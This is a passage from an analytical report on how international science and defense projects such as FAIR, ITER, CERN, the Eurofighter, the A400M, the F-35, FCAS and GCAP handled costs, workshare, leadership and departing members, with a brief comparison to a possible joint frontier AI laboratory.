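FAIR's founding treaty does not require members to pay for overruns. Germany therefore advanced the whole €518.2 million for First Science, with €449 million from the federal government and the rest from Hesse, the state where FAIR is located. The other members were supposed to contribute in proportion to their shares. By March 2024, Romania, Slovenia and Finland had together promised €42.5 million and paid €11.7 million.

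Poland later confirmed another €43.2 million, and by the end of 2025 every shareholder except India and Russia had confirmed its contribution. India still owed about €65 million for earlier extra costs. By then Germany had provided or promised €2.19 billion of the €2.71 billion in cash available to the project.

According to FAIR, the Russian state nuclear corporation Rosatom is still a shareholder in the company, and independent lawyers found no legal grounds for excluding it. Russia has continued to pay, except in 2022, but less than its share of the cash FAIR needs each year. FAIR also cannot count on Russia's share of the money for testing and starting up the machine. The FAIR Council approved €93.9 million for that work in 2026, but only €77.6 million was available without the blocked Russian contribution.

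FAIR has ordered replacements for the Russian parts, mainly in Europe. But at the end of 2025 the accelerator was 68 percent complete, compared with the 88 percent planned in the schedule that managers had revised in 2023. It was about as far behind the new plan as it had been behind the old one. The managers now mainly blamed long production times in partner countries and at some manufacturers.

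FAIR planned to begin its first experiments at the end of 2027, using beams from GSI's existing accelerators, and to start using SIS100 at the end of 2028. In February 2026 a fire damaged GSI buildings and equipment that FAIR needs to supply its beams. In March FAIR's managers were still assessing how long this would delay the experiments.

### When contributed parts worked well

In-kind payment worked best in the European XFEL's accelerator, which a consortium of laboratories led by DESY built. The accelerator consists of about 100 similar modules containing some 800 niobium cavities, the hollow structures that accelerate the electrons. European XFEL credits Italy with half of the cavities and 25 of the vessels that enclose the modules. Weise (2014), in *How to Produce 100 Superconducting Modules for the European XFEL*, called the accelerator the first project of this size to involve so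 many laboratories and to transfer mass production of the cavities and modules to industry.

Repetition helped for the same reason it did with ITER's superconducting strand. A factory that makes hundreds of cavities can learn from its early mistakes and replace a defective cavity with the next one it makes. FAIR has only a few feed boxes, so a supplier that fails to make one can delay a section of the ring.

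DESY, which led the European XFEL project, had operated accelerators since 1964 and could judge its partners' work or do some of it itself. An experienced host laboratory does not seem to be enough, however, because FAIR had one too, GSI. FAIR needed more kinds of specialized equipment than European XFEL, depended on Russia for much of it, and had years of arguments about money. ESS had no established laboratory leading the project, so it had to build up much of its central expertise while managing its partners.

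A large enough central cash reserve may matter even more. Neither of the German projects, the European XFEL and FAIR, had enough in reserve to cover its problems. The European XFEL's three main shareholders covered its shortfall, but FAIR needed much more money, and its members spent years discussing who would pay. A written rule for sharing cost overruns would have helped, although some governments might have refused to sign it.

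FAIR's in-kind system explains its delays better than its costs. Much of the cost increase came from the buildings, which FAIR paid for in cash. But by 2021, construction was going well enough that the accelerator components had become the main constraint on the schedule. The system also created administrative work. The auditors at BDO thought FAIR had a lot of rules for a company with about 100 staff, and FAIR told them that its international shareholders required the rules.

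## Multinational combat and transport aircraft

Partners in a research facility build one machine and share it, whereas governments that develop a military aircraft together each buy their own fleet, often of more than a hundred. They therefore need a design that suits several air forces. Some of these governments also have companies at home that could build the whole aircraft and would prefer to do so.

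Five recent programs differ mainly in who is in charge. Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain run the Eurofighter by consensus. Seven governments ordered the A400M transport from Airbus at a fixed price. The United States leads the F-35. France, Germany and Spain began developing a new fighter in 2017 and abandoned it in June 2026, after arguing for years over who would lead. Britain, Italy and Japan have set up a jointly owned company to design their own fighter.

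### How France left the Eurofighter

In 1983 the air forces of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain began planning a common fighter for the mid-1990s. The next year their governments signed an accord in Madrid to build 800 to 1,000 aircraft for about $15 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Five West European states to co-produce fighter plane*.

Ritchie (2025), in *Eurofighter Typhoon*, uses British official records to trace the talks. Michael Heseltine, the British defense secretary, argued that a national fighter would cost 15 to 20 percent more to develop than a joint one. But the French air force wanted a lighter aircraft that could also attack ground targets, and France later asked for a carrier-capable version. The other four countries wanted a larger wing and more power for air combat. By June 1985 France was proposing engines with 84 kilonewtons of thrust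 and Britain 91.7, a difference of 9 percent.

The bigger problem was leadership. France wanted the design office in Paris and a French technical director. Its main fighter company, Dassault, claimed that it should lead the project and that it could not share technical information until the governments had committed themselves. Dassault was already building a demonstrator for its own fighter, later called Rafale, so it lost little by waiting. The other governments began to suspect that France was delaying the joint aircraft on purpose.

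In Turin on 2 August 1985, Britain, Germany and Italy signed an agreement without France. Spain joined them in September. Ritchie thinks the project probably benefited from France's absence, because the problems of managing four countries would have been worse with five. That seems right, although British records are not the best guide to French motives.

The remaining four also struggled to agree. To keep Germany in the programme, they had limited the aircraft's empty weight to 9.75 tonnes. Five months later the manufacturers calculated that an aircraft meeting the air forces' full requirements would weigh about 10.5 tonnes. Germany treated the limit as a way to control costs, while Britain cared more about performance. The four first asked for radar bids in 1986 but did not settle on a radar until 1990. The deadlock ended only when GEC, a British company, bought the radar business of the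 struggling British bidder that three of the four preferred.

France paid far more for Rafale than it had expected, because it never found a partner. But the program was simpler to manage, with almost all the work in France.

### Work in proportion to planned orders

The four Eurofighter partners divided production according to how many aircraft each planned to buy, much as the European Space Agency divides contracts according to its members' contributions. Each partner also has its own final assembly line.

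The rule caused trouble when orders changed. Britain and Germany had each planned to buy 250 aircraft, which entitled each to a third of the work. *pounds 10bn Eurofighter deal agreed at last* (Welsby, 1996) reports that after reunification Germany decided it needed only 140 but still wanted a third. After a year of argument, Germany raised its order to about 180, and the two governments agreed on a new formula in January 1996. Britain's share of production rose to 37 or 38 percent, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1996), which matched its planned 232 of the 620 aircraft. Germany's 180 made up 29 percent of the total.

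Tying work to planned orders gives governments a reason to promise more aircraft than they can afford. Britain had promised its partners that it would buy 232, but Britain's National Audit Office (2010) found that the defense ministry had not budgeted for them realistically. In 2004 the ministry removed £1 billion of funding for its last 88 aircraft, assuming that its partners would drop theirs too. Flight International reported that a parliamentary committee later called this assumption "over-optimistic" because the contract did not support it. Britain eventually ordered 40 aircraft in the last batch, 24 of them to replace aircraft it had passed on to Saudi Arabia. Germany also cut its order again, from 180 to 143, according to DW.

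### What British auditors found

The best public figures on the Eurofighter's cost are in the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon Project* (2011), which uses the aircraft's British name. They cover only Britain's share:

| | Approved | Forecast in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Development | £3.2 billion | £6.7 billion |
| Production | £13.5 billion | £13.5 billion |
| Aircraft | 232 | 160 |
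| Cost per aircraft, with development | £72 million | £126 million |
| First delivery | December 1998 | June 2003 |

Britain bought 160 aircraft instead of 232, so its production budget looks better controlled than it was. The cost per aircraft rose by 75 percent, partly because Britain had to spread the development cost over fewer aircraft. Development cost £6.7 billion, which came to £42 million per aircraft but would have been £29 million if Britain had bought all 232.

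The auditors attributed 22 of the 54 months of delay to the way the four countries worked together and the other 32 to difficult technology, made harder by rigid workshare rules. They also traced £2.2 billion of extra cost to inefficient joint management, obligations to partners and complex technology, but could not separate these causes. Their consultants found that the aircraft cost about as much to produce as comparable types. The approved budget had therefore been too low from the start, regardless of who managed the project.

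Typhoon upgrades test the effect of consensus more directly. All four governments had to agree to a joint upgrade, and they often wanted different things. British pilots flew 10,000 hours in Typhoons in 2008–09, while no other partner's pilots flew 4,000, and Britain wanted to attack ground targets sooner than its partners did. Britain added a basic ground-attack capability to its oldest aircraft on its own in four years for £119 million. In April 2005, it asked industry for a joint version for the next batch of aircraft. It expected delivery to begin in June 2012, at a cost to Britain of £445 million. The joint upgrade was more ambitious, so consensus cannot account for the whole difference. But industry took a year to produce an acceptable proposal, and the four countries had to agree on how to share the test aircraft.

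The pattern was similar for spare parts. Britain's own maintenance contracts with BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce were largely meeting their targets, but the joint contracts for aircraft spares and repairs were not. The air force had to take parts from some aircraft to keep others flying.

### The A400M and its fixed price

In 1997, governments planned to buy 291 A400M military transport aircraft, but they had cut that to 180 by the time they signed the contract in 2003, according to Bruxelles2's *The Airbus A400M* (2009). Italy, which had once wanted 44, dropped out, as did Portugal. The remaining seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and Britain) bought the aircraft through OCCAR, a European agency that manages joint arms projects.

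OCCAR gave Airbus a single contract for development and production, at a fixed price of about €20 billion. In theory this avoided the Eurofighter's problems, because one company would manage the work and pay for any cost overruns. Airbus had never built a military transport, and it accepted the price before anyone had designed the aircraft in detail.

European governments pressed Airbus to buy a European engine, although it had leaned toward a cheaper bid from Pratt & Whitney Canada. Airbus chose Europrop, a consortium of ITP, MTU, Safran and the German arm of Rolls-Royce. None of these companies had made a propeller engine this powerful, and they had to design it together. Their engine-control software was late and delayed the first flight until December 2009, two months after France should have received its first aircraft. Pratt & Whitney Canada would also have had to develop a new engine,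 so it might have been late too.

By then Airbus expected to spend €5.2 billion more than planned and was threatening to stop work. The governments could have held it to the contract, but they needed the aircraft and did not want to lose the jobs. They agreed on a rescue in principle in March 2010. AIN's *A400M disputes resolved and engine certified* (2011) gives the final terms:

- The governments paid €2 billion more.
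- They provided another €1.5 billion, which Airbus would repay from future exports.
- They took 170 aircraft instead of 180.

Airbus had to absorb the other €1.7 billion. By the end of 2010 it had set aside more than €2.3 billion for losses on the aircraft, and it expected to break even only if it sold some abroad. Excluding inflation, the price per aircraft rose from €111 million to €129 million, or €138 million including the repayable money.

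According to Bruxelles2's *The end of the ordeal for the A400M* (2011), the German defense ministry was pleased to have cut its share of the increase from €1 billion to about €670 million. Germany did this partly by taking fewer aircraft, which, as with the Eurofighter, spread the fixed costs over fewer planes.

France received the first A400M in 2013, almost four years late. The 2010 rescue did not last, and in March 2017 Airbus and its customers started renegotiating to give the program "a sustainable contractual basis" (Engineering News, *Airbus signs amended contract with launch customers for A400M airlifter*). They signed another amended contract in 2019. In April 2024 OCCAR was still signing a support contract meant to settle years of technical and availability problems with the engine (Hill, 2024, *OCCAR says it resolved longstanding issues over A400M engine*). In June 2025 France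 and Spain agreed to take seven aircraft earlier than planned, under a deal to keep the production line going (Airbus, 2025).

### The F-35 and its lead partner

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter with eight original foreign partners. The United States sorted them into three tiers by how much they paid toward development. Britain, which paid about $2 billion, was alone in the top tier. Italy and the Netherlands were in the second, and Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway and Turkey were in the third. A higher tier brought more staff in the program office and more say over requirements, but no partner could outvote the United States.

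Companies from the F-35 partner countries competed for contracts without a guaranteed workshare, and the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, was supposed to choose the best value. Some still did very well, such as BAE Systems, which makes the rear fuselage of every F-35. Politics still played a part, since Italy and Japan each have a final assembly line, even though Japan is only a customer.

If shared control were the main reason that joint aircraft cost too much, the F-35 should have done much better than the Eurofighter. It did not. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) gives these American estimates, which include inflation:

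| | 2001 | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | $34 billion | $55 billion | $87 billion |
| Procurement | $197 billion | $336 billion | $394 billion |
| Total, with construction of bases | $233 billion | $396 billion | $485 billion |

The total more than doubled, although the United States now plans to buy about 400 fewer aircraft than it did in 2001. The original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. Some of the later increase pays for Block 4, a set of upgrades that were not in the original plan, but the cost of Block 4 itself rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. The program now expects to finish a reduced version of Block 4 in 2031, five years after the full version was due.

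GAO blames most of the early overrun on starting production before the design was ready and on not knowing enough about the technology. Neither had much to do with the foreign partners. But the American air force, navy and marines each needed their own version, so even the lead partner had to find compromises among its own services.

Deliveries have not become more reliable over time. Lockheed Martin delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. The contracts let the company earn part of its on-time bonus for aircraft up to 60 days late.

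The aircraft are also hard to keep flying. They could perform at least one of their missions 67 percent of the time in fiscal year 2021 and 44 percent in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). In November 2026, GAO's *F-35 Program* reported that the Pentagon lacked reliable records for its 26 million F-35 parts, which were worth about $31 billion and spread over more than 700 sites.

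American leadership brought scale to the F-35 program. Lockheed Martin had delivered more than 1,100 of the aircraft by 2025, about twice as many as the Eurofighter's partners and first export customers had ordered by 2011. The program also never came close to breaking up over who should lead it. These are considerable advantages, but the program was still expensive and late.

### Turkey's removal

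The F-35 also shows what a lead partner can do to a smaller one. Turkey joined in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. Turkish companies made more than 900 of the parts, including sections of the center fuselage, and were the only supplier of some.

Turkey then bought a Russian air-defense system, the S-400. American officials feared its radar could help Russia learn to detect the F-35, and they warned Turkey that it could not have both. The first S-400 parts arrived in July 2019, and within a week the United States announced that it was removing Turkey from the F-35 program. It sent Turkish pilots home and kept the aircraft Turkey had bought. The remaining partners later signed a new agreement without Turkey.

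Turkey objected that it had met its obligations to the program and had no fair process in which to defend itself. The objection failed because the United States controlled the aircraft, software and training. In a program run by consensus, Turkey might have been able to block its own removal.

Removing Turkey meant finding and qualifying new suppliers, which the Pentagon estimated would cost $500 million to $600 million. The Pentagon let Turkish firms continue making some parts for several years while it did this. Competitive contracts had made the replacement harder because they had given Turkey a lot of work, though it had paid for only a small part of development. The program was large enough to absorb the cost, whereas FAIR had far less money to replace its Russian parts.

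### The Franco-German-Spanish fighter

In July 2017 President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel decided that France and Germany would develop a new fighter together, and Spain later joined. The fighter was the centerpiece of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), which would also include drones and a shared data network. Airbus (2018) expected the fighter to start replacing Eurofighters and Rafales between 2035 and 2040. Brussels Signal (2026) puts the estimated cost at around €100 billion.

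The governments made Dassault the lead company for the fighter and Airbus its main partner, but they also wanted to share the work equally. Once Spain had joined, Dassault was supposed to lead a project in which Airbus represented two of the three customers, Germany and Spain.

Dassault and Airbus disagreed about what leadership meant. Work on the fighter stalled from the summer of 2021 until December 2022, when Dassault Aviation announced an agreement with Airbus. The dispute had resumed by July 2025. According to SLDinfo's *How to Manage the New Fighter Project* (2025), Dassault's chief executive, Eric Trappier, wanted one company clearly in charge and pointed to Neuron, an experimental drone that Dassault had built with firms from six countries. Chancellor Friedrich Merz wanted to keep the existing division of work.

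Neuron was a reasonable model for a prototype but a weak one for a fighter. The Neuron partners built a single drone, so they didn't have to divide up decades of production, and a government that was unhappy with its share had not lost much. With the fighter, Germany would have been paying for a large part of a €100 billion program. Airbus had built Eurofighters for years, and neither the company nor the German government wanted it to become a supplier to Dassault.

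The next phase would have cost about €5 billion and produced a flying demonstrator by 2029 or 2030. SLDinfo's *An Update on FCAS* (2025) reports that the governments tried to regain control in December 2025 by asking their air chiefs to review what each country needed. France still needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany needed neither capability. Both companies had made clear that they were prepared to proceed separately.

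After nine years, the countries had not flown a demonstrator. Merz told Macron on 6 June 2026 that the companies could not agree, and a German official confirmed two days later that the countries would no longer pursue a joint fighter.

Jean-Pierre Maulny, of the French think tank IRIS, blames the original decision to split the work 50/50 under French leadership without considering whether that arrangement could work. SLDinfo's *From Fighter to Cloud* quotes his argument that Dassault should have had a larger share of the fighter because it knew more about building one. A larger share for Dassault would have made engineering sense, but Germany would have been paying for French industry to extend its lead, and the German parliament would have had little apparent reason to agree.

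As in 1985, France needed a carrier aircraft, Dassault insisted on leading, and Dassault could build a fighter without its partners. The main difference is that Heseltine and his colleagues set a deadline and went ahead without France after two and a half years.

Airbus soon formed Team Gen 6 with seven other German companies and several Spanish ones to continue work on a fighter, according to Singsit's *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse* (2026). By the end of October, Airbus was also seeking a deal on the British-Italian-Japanese fighter, according to Euronews' *Airbus vise un accord sur le chasseur UK-Japon-Italie après l'échec du projet* (2026).

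### The British-Italian-Japanese fighter

Britain, Italy and Japan merged their plans for a new fighter into the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 and signed a treaty a year later. They want the aircraft in service by 2035.

The treaty created an international body, based in England, that manages the program for all three governments and places the contracts. BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of Edgewing, the joint company responsible for the design. The partners also shared out the top jobs, so the government body's first head was Japanese and Edgewing's was Italian.

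Edgewing's three owners are equal partners, so it avoids the quarrel over leadership that ended FCAS. It can settle design questions internally, whereas Dassault and Airbus had to negotiate as rivals. Eurofighter also has a joint company, but that company mostly coordinates work that the four national firms do at home. It is too early to know whether Edgewing will be different, because its owners will still compete for the work and can still disagree.

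GCAP also depended on national budgets, and a delay by one of its three governments put the shared schedule at risk. Britain delayed its defense spending plan and provided the money for GCAP only on the day the program's cash was due to run out, according to *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026). Two days later, *Multibillion-dollar contract secures 'major step forward' for GCAP fighter jet* (Kington, 2026) reported that the three governments had awarded a £4.6 billion development contract.

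In October 2026 Edgewing opened an engineering site in Turin. *Edgewing opens first GCAP engineering site in Turin* (West, 2026) reported that British and Japanese sites would follow in the coming months. Each of the three countries will thus have its own site, although a single site would presumably be simpler to run.

By late 2026, GCAP had a contract, a growing company and other countries interested in joining, while the FCAS fighter project had ended. A deal with Airbus could bring in German money and orders, but it would also reopen the division of work, as Spain's arrival did for the Eurofighter in 1985. Replacing GCAP's equal three-way split with one for four partners would not be easy.

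### Five programs compared

| | Partners | Who decides | Early estimate | Later cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter (British share) | 4 | All four must agree | £16.7 billion for 232 aircraft | £20.2 billion for 160 | 4.5 years |
| A400M | 7 | Airbus manages the work; the governments negotiate the contract jointly | €20 billion for 180 aircraft | €25.2 billion for 170, as estimated in 2010 | Almost 4 years |
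| F-35 (American costs) | 9, then 8 | United States | $233 billion | $485 billion | Over 10 years |
| FCAS fighter | 3 | Governments and companies had to agree | About €100 billion | Canceled | No demonstrator after 9 years |
| GCAP | 3 | Three equal partners; major decisions probably need all of them | No agreed public total | £4.6 billion contract in 2026 | Due in 2035 |

The programs' cost figures are not comparable, because they cover different things in different prices. The F-35 total includes two decades of inflation and a major upgrade, while the A400M figure leaves out Airbus's losses after 2010. The delays are easier to compare, and the F-35, which has the clearest leader, has the longest. But the F-35 has been built in large numbers, while no FCAS fighter has been built yet. A lead partner seems to be better at holding a program together than at keeping it on schedule.

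### Secrecy, export vetoes and national champions

Unlike CERN's members, military partners have secrets to protect from each other. In 2006 a British minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 unless it received the technology to operate the aircraft independently. Britain had to make this threat even though it had paid more than any other foreign partner. The two governments reached an agreement that December, but the United States kept control of the main software.

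Secrecy also makes a program harder to supervise. In 2026 the Pentagon blocked publication of GAO's annual F-35 review for the first time in more than 20 years, according to South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time in over 20* (2026). The review went to four congressional committees, but Britain's defense ministry had not seen it by September, according to a minister's written answer reported in Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). A partner can therefore spend billions on an aircraft without seeing GAO's assessment of the program.

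Export vetoes are another problem. Each Eurofighter contains German parts, so Germany can block a sale that another partner has negotiated. It held up a British sale of more Eurofighters to Saudi Arabia for about five years, until January 2024, and held up one to Turkey until 2025. These vetoes affect costs as well as diplomacy, because partners count on exports to keep their factories busy. Airbus also agreed to repay part of the A400M rescue from export sales. Japan had to relax its strict export rules in 2024 so that the GCAP partners could sell their fighter to other countries.

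Frontier AI resembles combat aircraft more than particle physics in these respects. Its most valuable secrets are a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training, and the training methods. Anyone who obtains the weights can copy the model, so a government that contributed them to a joint AI laboratory might refuse to let its partners hold them, as the United States did with the F-35's software. The United States also restricts exports of advanced AI chips. If a joint laboratory depended on those chips, the US government could veto where it expanded, regardless of the voting rules in its founding treaty.

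A few AI companies, mostly American and Chinese, are in a position like Dassault's because they can already train the most capable models without help from another country. The home government of such a company would have to persuade it to share its best work with competitors, or join a joint laboratory without it. Dassault's partners offered it money, a large market and the title of leader, but it still preferred to build its own aircraft when they would not give it control.

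## Members that left, were suspended, underpaid or returned

France could leave the Eurofighter talks in 1985 because it had signed no final agreement, and the United States could remove Turkey from the F-35 program because it controlled the aircraft. Members of a treaty organization have less freedom on paper, but in practice they can leave, stay but pay less than they promised, or behave so badly that the other members want them out.

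### How the United States left ITER and came back

The United States spent much of the 1990s designing ITER with Europe, Japan and Russia. Their first design was much larger than the reactor now under construction and would have produced three times as much fusion power. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) reports that the United States withdrew in 1999, after Congress questioned whether the design was technically sound and objected to its size and cost.

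GAO treats the redesign that followed as a response to the American exit, although the partners had begun looking for a cheaper version the year before. They roughly halved the cost, to about $5 billion, by aiming for a tenfold power gain instead of ignition, the point at which a plasma stays hot without outside heating.

President George W. Bush announced in January 2003 that the United States would rejoin ITER. According to GAO, scientific advances had made the government more confident that the smaller design would work. The United States later agreed to pay 13 percent of the cost of running and dismantling the reactor, in addition to its one-eleventh share of the construction cost. In 2006 the Department of Energy estimated the 13 percent share at about $1.5 billion.

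After rejoining ITER, the United States owed the same share of construction as Russia, which had never left. It also got the smaller, cheaper reactor that Congress had wanted, while the other partners paid for the redesign. It lost little by leaving, mainly because nobody had yet signed a treaty to build the reactor.

The United States may have lost some knowledge of the design by leaving the project. American officials told GAO that when they signed the treaty in 2006, they understood the design to be 80 to 90 percent complete. It turned out to be about 40 percent complete. American engineers might have noticed the gap if they had stayed on the design team, though the EU had also described the design as complete.

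### Spain and Britain

Spain left CERN in 1969, mainly to save money, and returned in 1983. CERN managed fairly easily without it, and the other members built a new accelerator 7 kilometers around while Spain was away. CERN's members pay in cash, so a departure reduces the budget but doesn't leave a component without a supplier. Spanish physicists probably lost more than CERN did. Because CERN charges new members for existing equipment, a government can't count on saving money by leaving during construction and returning once the machine works.

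Britain took part in ITER through Euratom, Europe's legal member, and lost its place when it left Euratom along with the EU. It could have stayed by associating with Euratom's research program, as Switzerland did when the ITER treaty was signed. Science|Business reported that Britain decided against this after missing out on too many large construction contracts. A Financial Times story, *EU rebuffs UK attempt to continue collaborating on nuclear fusion experiment*, gives a similar reason, that Britain did not think the program was good value for money.

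Britain then looked for a way to work with ITER directly, but the EU insisted that it join the Euratom research program first. The ITER contracts of dozens of British scientists were due to end that August. Under the treaty, both a cooperation agreement and full membership require a unanimous vote of the ITER Council, so Russia, then at war in Ukraine, could have vetoed a British return.

Britain's departure did not reduce what Euratom owes ITER. The other six ITER members lost no money, and the remaining European governments have to cover Euratom's share without a British contribution.

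### Paying less without leaving

The treaty barred the United States from leaving ITER before October 2017, but it could not make Congress pay on time. For 2008 the Department of Energy requested $160 million, and Congress initially provided about $11 million. Funding later recovered, according to GAO:

| Fiscal year | American funding for ITER | Share of the US fusion budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $80 million | 22% |
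| 2012 | $105 million | 27% |
| 2013 | $124 million | 33% |
| 2014 | $200 million | 40% |
| 2015 (requested) | $150 million | 36% |

The last column helps explain why Congress was reluctant to pay more. ITER competes for money with American fusion laboratories, and both the House and Senate appropriations committees worried that it would crowd them out. The Obama administration had capped ITER funding at $225 million a year, but Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that the administration never came close to requesting that much.

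By mid-2013 the US Department of Energy had spent $541 million on its share of ITER and expected to spend another $3.4 billion. Spending the rest would take 15 years at $225 million a year and more than 22 years at $150 million a year, even if the delay added nothing to the cost.

GAO found that delays had added about $544 million to the American estimate since 2008. Some of the delays came from ITER's late schedule and others from limits on American funding, but GAO did not separate the cost of the two. The department now expected to deliver its last components in 2030, ten years after ITER was officially due to start. Not all of these would have been late, since ITER needs some equipment only for later stages of operation.

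Edmund Synakowski, who ran the department's fusion program, defended the $150 million request by saying that ITER had no reliable schedule. Ned Sauthoff, who ran the American ITER project, told the same meeting that the request would delay his work further. They were probably both right. ITER could not set a reliable schedule without knowing when its members would deliver, and the United States did not want to pay for fast delivery until ITER had one.

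In April 2014 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funds the department, threatened to delete the $150 million. She said it might be "an opportunity to experience the power of the purse". Congress eventually provided the money.

Feinstein's threat may have done some good. ITER's leaders were under pressure from both Congress and the 2013 management review, and Iotti, the Council's chair, promised to carry out all the review's recommendations. Many of the same criticisms had appeared in a 2011 review, with less effect. But such a threat is a crude way to improve management, because it also makes American deliveries harder to plan.

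### How CERN ended its cooperation with Russia

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes worked there under a five-year cooperation agreement. Such agreements renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but left the agreement in place. In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew it, and CERN ended the cooperation without breaking a treaty by letting the agreement expire on 30 November 2024.

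Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion. CERN and its partners spent more than two years helping some of them find new employers, giving priority to those who could not safely go home and those the experiments most needed. About 90 found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to their data for a year.

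CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding to run the experiments, and equipment worth 50 million francs that had been promised for upgrades. The equipment is worth about 1 percent of what CERN spent on materials to build the Large Hadron Collider.

CERN still works with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is formally an international organization with 16 member countries, but Physics Today reports that nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its staff come from Russia. CERN's Council decided not to end its agreement with the institute, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, although it allows no new joint projects. Critics want CERN to end this cooperation too, while supporters see it as a way to keep communication open until the war ends.

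### Why Russia is still a member of ITER

The ITER Agreement has no rule for expelling a member. Jan Panek, a senior European Commission official, told the European Parliament this in March 2022, according to Science|Business' *Russian participation in ITER nuclear fusion project ‘not an easy subject’* (2022). He thought some form of sanction was technically possible but would be hard to agree on, and China and India had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Every member, including Russia, would have to ratify a treaty amendment allowing expulsion, and ending the treaty would also need Russia's consent.

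ITER also depends on Russian parts. Russia made a 200-tonne ring-shaped magnet coil. When it was shipped, Leonid Khimchenko of Russia's ITER center said that without it "the tokamak will not work" (Euronews, 2022). Russia is also responsible for eight of the gyrotrons, the microwave sources that heat the plasma, which was a third of the total planned in 2022. Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions* also lists switchgear, electrical connections and equipment that protects the magnets among Russia's contributions.

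Khimchenko later told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that Russia's contribution was practically indispensable (*West unable to exclude Russia from ITER project*). He has an interest in saying so, but the same is true of most members' contributions, because ITER has few spare suppliers for its largest parts. Replacing Russian parts had already added to FAIR's delays.

The war has caused practical problems for ITER, even though the project is technically exempt from the sanctions (Research Professional News, *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*). Russia had planned to ship the big coil in May 2022, but European ports were closed to Russian ships, and the coil did not leave until November. This probably did not delay the reactor, because ITER had already stopped assembly for repairs. EU auditors suggested that Russia's involvement would cause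 delays and raise costs, which ITER disputed (Research Professional News, *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*). In October 2024 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, admitted to "some difficulties" (GPS Daily, *Fusion project with Russia faces rough sea*).

In May 2025, three members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how it planned to end Russia's role in ITER. One of them, Teodorescu Måwe, called Russia's membership deeply problematic in *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025), but accepted that excluding one party could endanger the whole project. EU energy commissioner Dan Jørgensen confirmed that the EU could not exclude Russia, according to KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*.

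Lapenko, writing for a Ukrainian energy-policy group in *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), says ITER gives Russia access to superconductors, cryogenics and other technology with possible military uses. She argues that CERN's decision proves the real obstacle is a lack of political will. In July 2026, Russia's science minister visited the site with a 20-person delegation (ITER's *Member visit*). ITER has also signed a cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, which Lapenko links to Russia's defense sector. Jørgensen visited on 7 September and called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" (ITER's *European Commission visit*). Two days later, Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) called the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology a dilemma.

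Lapenko is right that CERN made a political choice, but it was a much easier one. CERN could let an agreement expire and replace a small contribution, whereas ITER's other members would have to break or rewrite a treaty and replace parts that only Russia had agreed to make. European governments could take the more limited step of restricting what Russian engineers receive, because under Article 20 no member has to transfer technology in violation of its export controls. Russia might respond by withholding parts.

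### Exit rules side by side

ITER's exit rule, Article 26, is stricter than those of CERN and the International Space Station. Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek* reprints CERN's rule, and JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* gives the station's.

| | ITER | CERN | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest exit | Ten years after the treaty took effect | Seven years after the convention took effect | Any time |
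| Exit takes effect | End of the financial year after the year of notice | End of the financial year after the year of notice | At least one year after notice |
| What a departing member owes | Its whole construction contribution, plus its share of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | The withdrawal article sets no exit payment | Terms that the partners try to negotiate |
| Who cannot leave | Euratom, as host | Nobody | Nobody |
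| Expulsion | No rule | Possible if a member fails to meet its obligations | No rule |

An ITER member that gave notice at any time in 2027 would leave at the end of 2028, one to two years later.

CERN members can also leave a single program, subject to any minimum period the Council has set, according to Overheid.nl's copy of the convention (1953). They must stay in at least one part of the basic program to remain members. A government that dislikes one project can therefore save money without leaving CERN.

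The differences mostly have practical explanations. A space station partner owns its modules, so if it leaves, the others need to negotiate over hardware in orbit. CERN can replace a departing member's cash more easily than ITER can replace the parts a departing member was due to supply. Euratom cannot leave ITER because the reactor stands on its territory.

ITER's schedule gives members another chance to block the project. The treaty took effect in October 2007 and lasts 35 years. The Council can extend it by up to ten years, to 2052, but the EU's auditors now expect the project to end in 2059, so the members would need to amend the treaty or sign a new one. Even the ten-year extension requires a unanimous decision by 2036, before deuterium-tritium operation begins. Any member could refuse, or ask for something in return.

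### Whether these rules bind a parliament

The space station treaty mostly doesn't bind its partners to pay. *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement (IGA)* (2014) explains that the partners chose a treaty between governments partly because each needed to commit billions over many years. But every payment under it depends on available funds, so a parliament can refuse the money without breaking the treaty.

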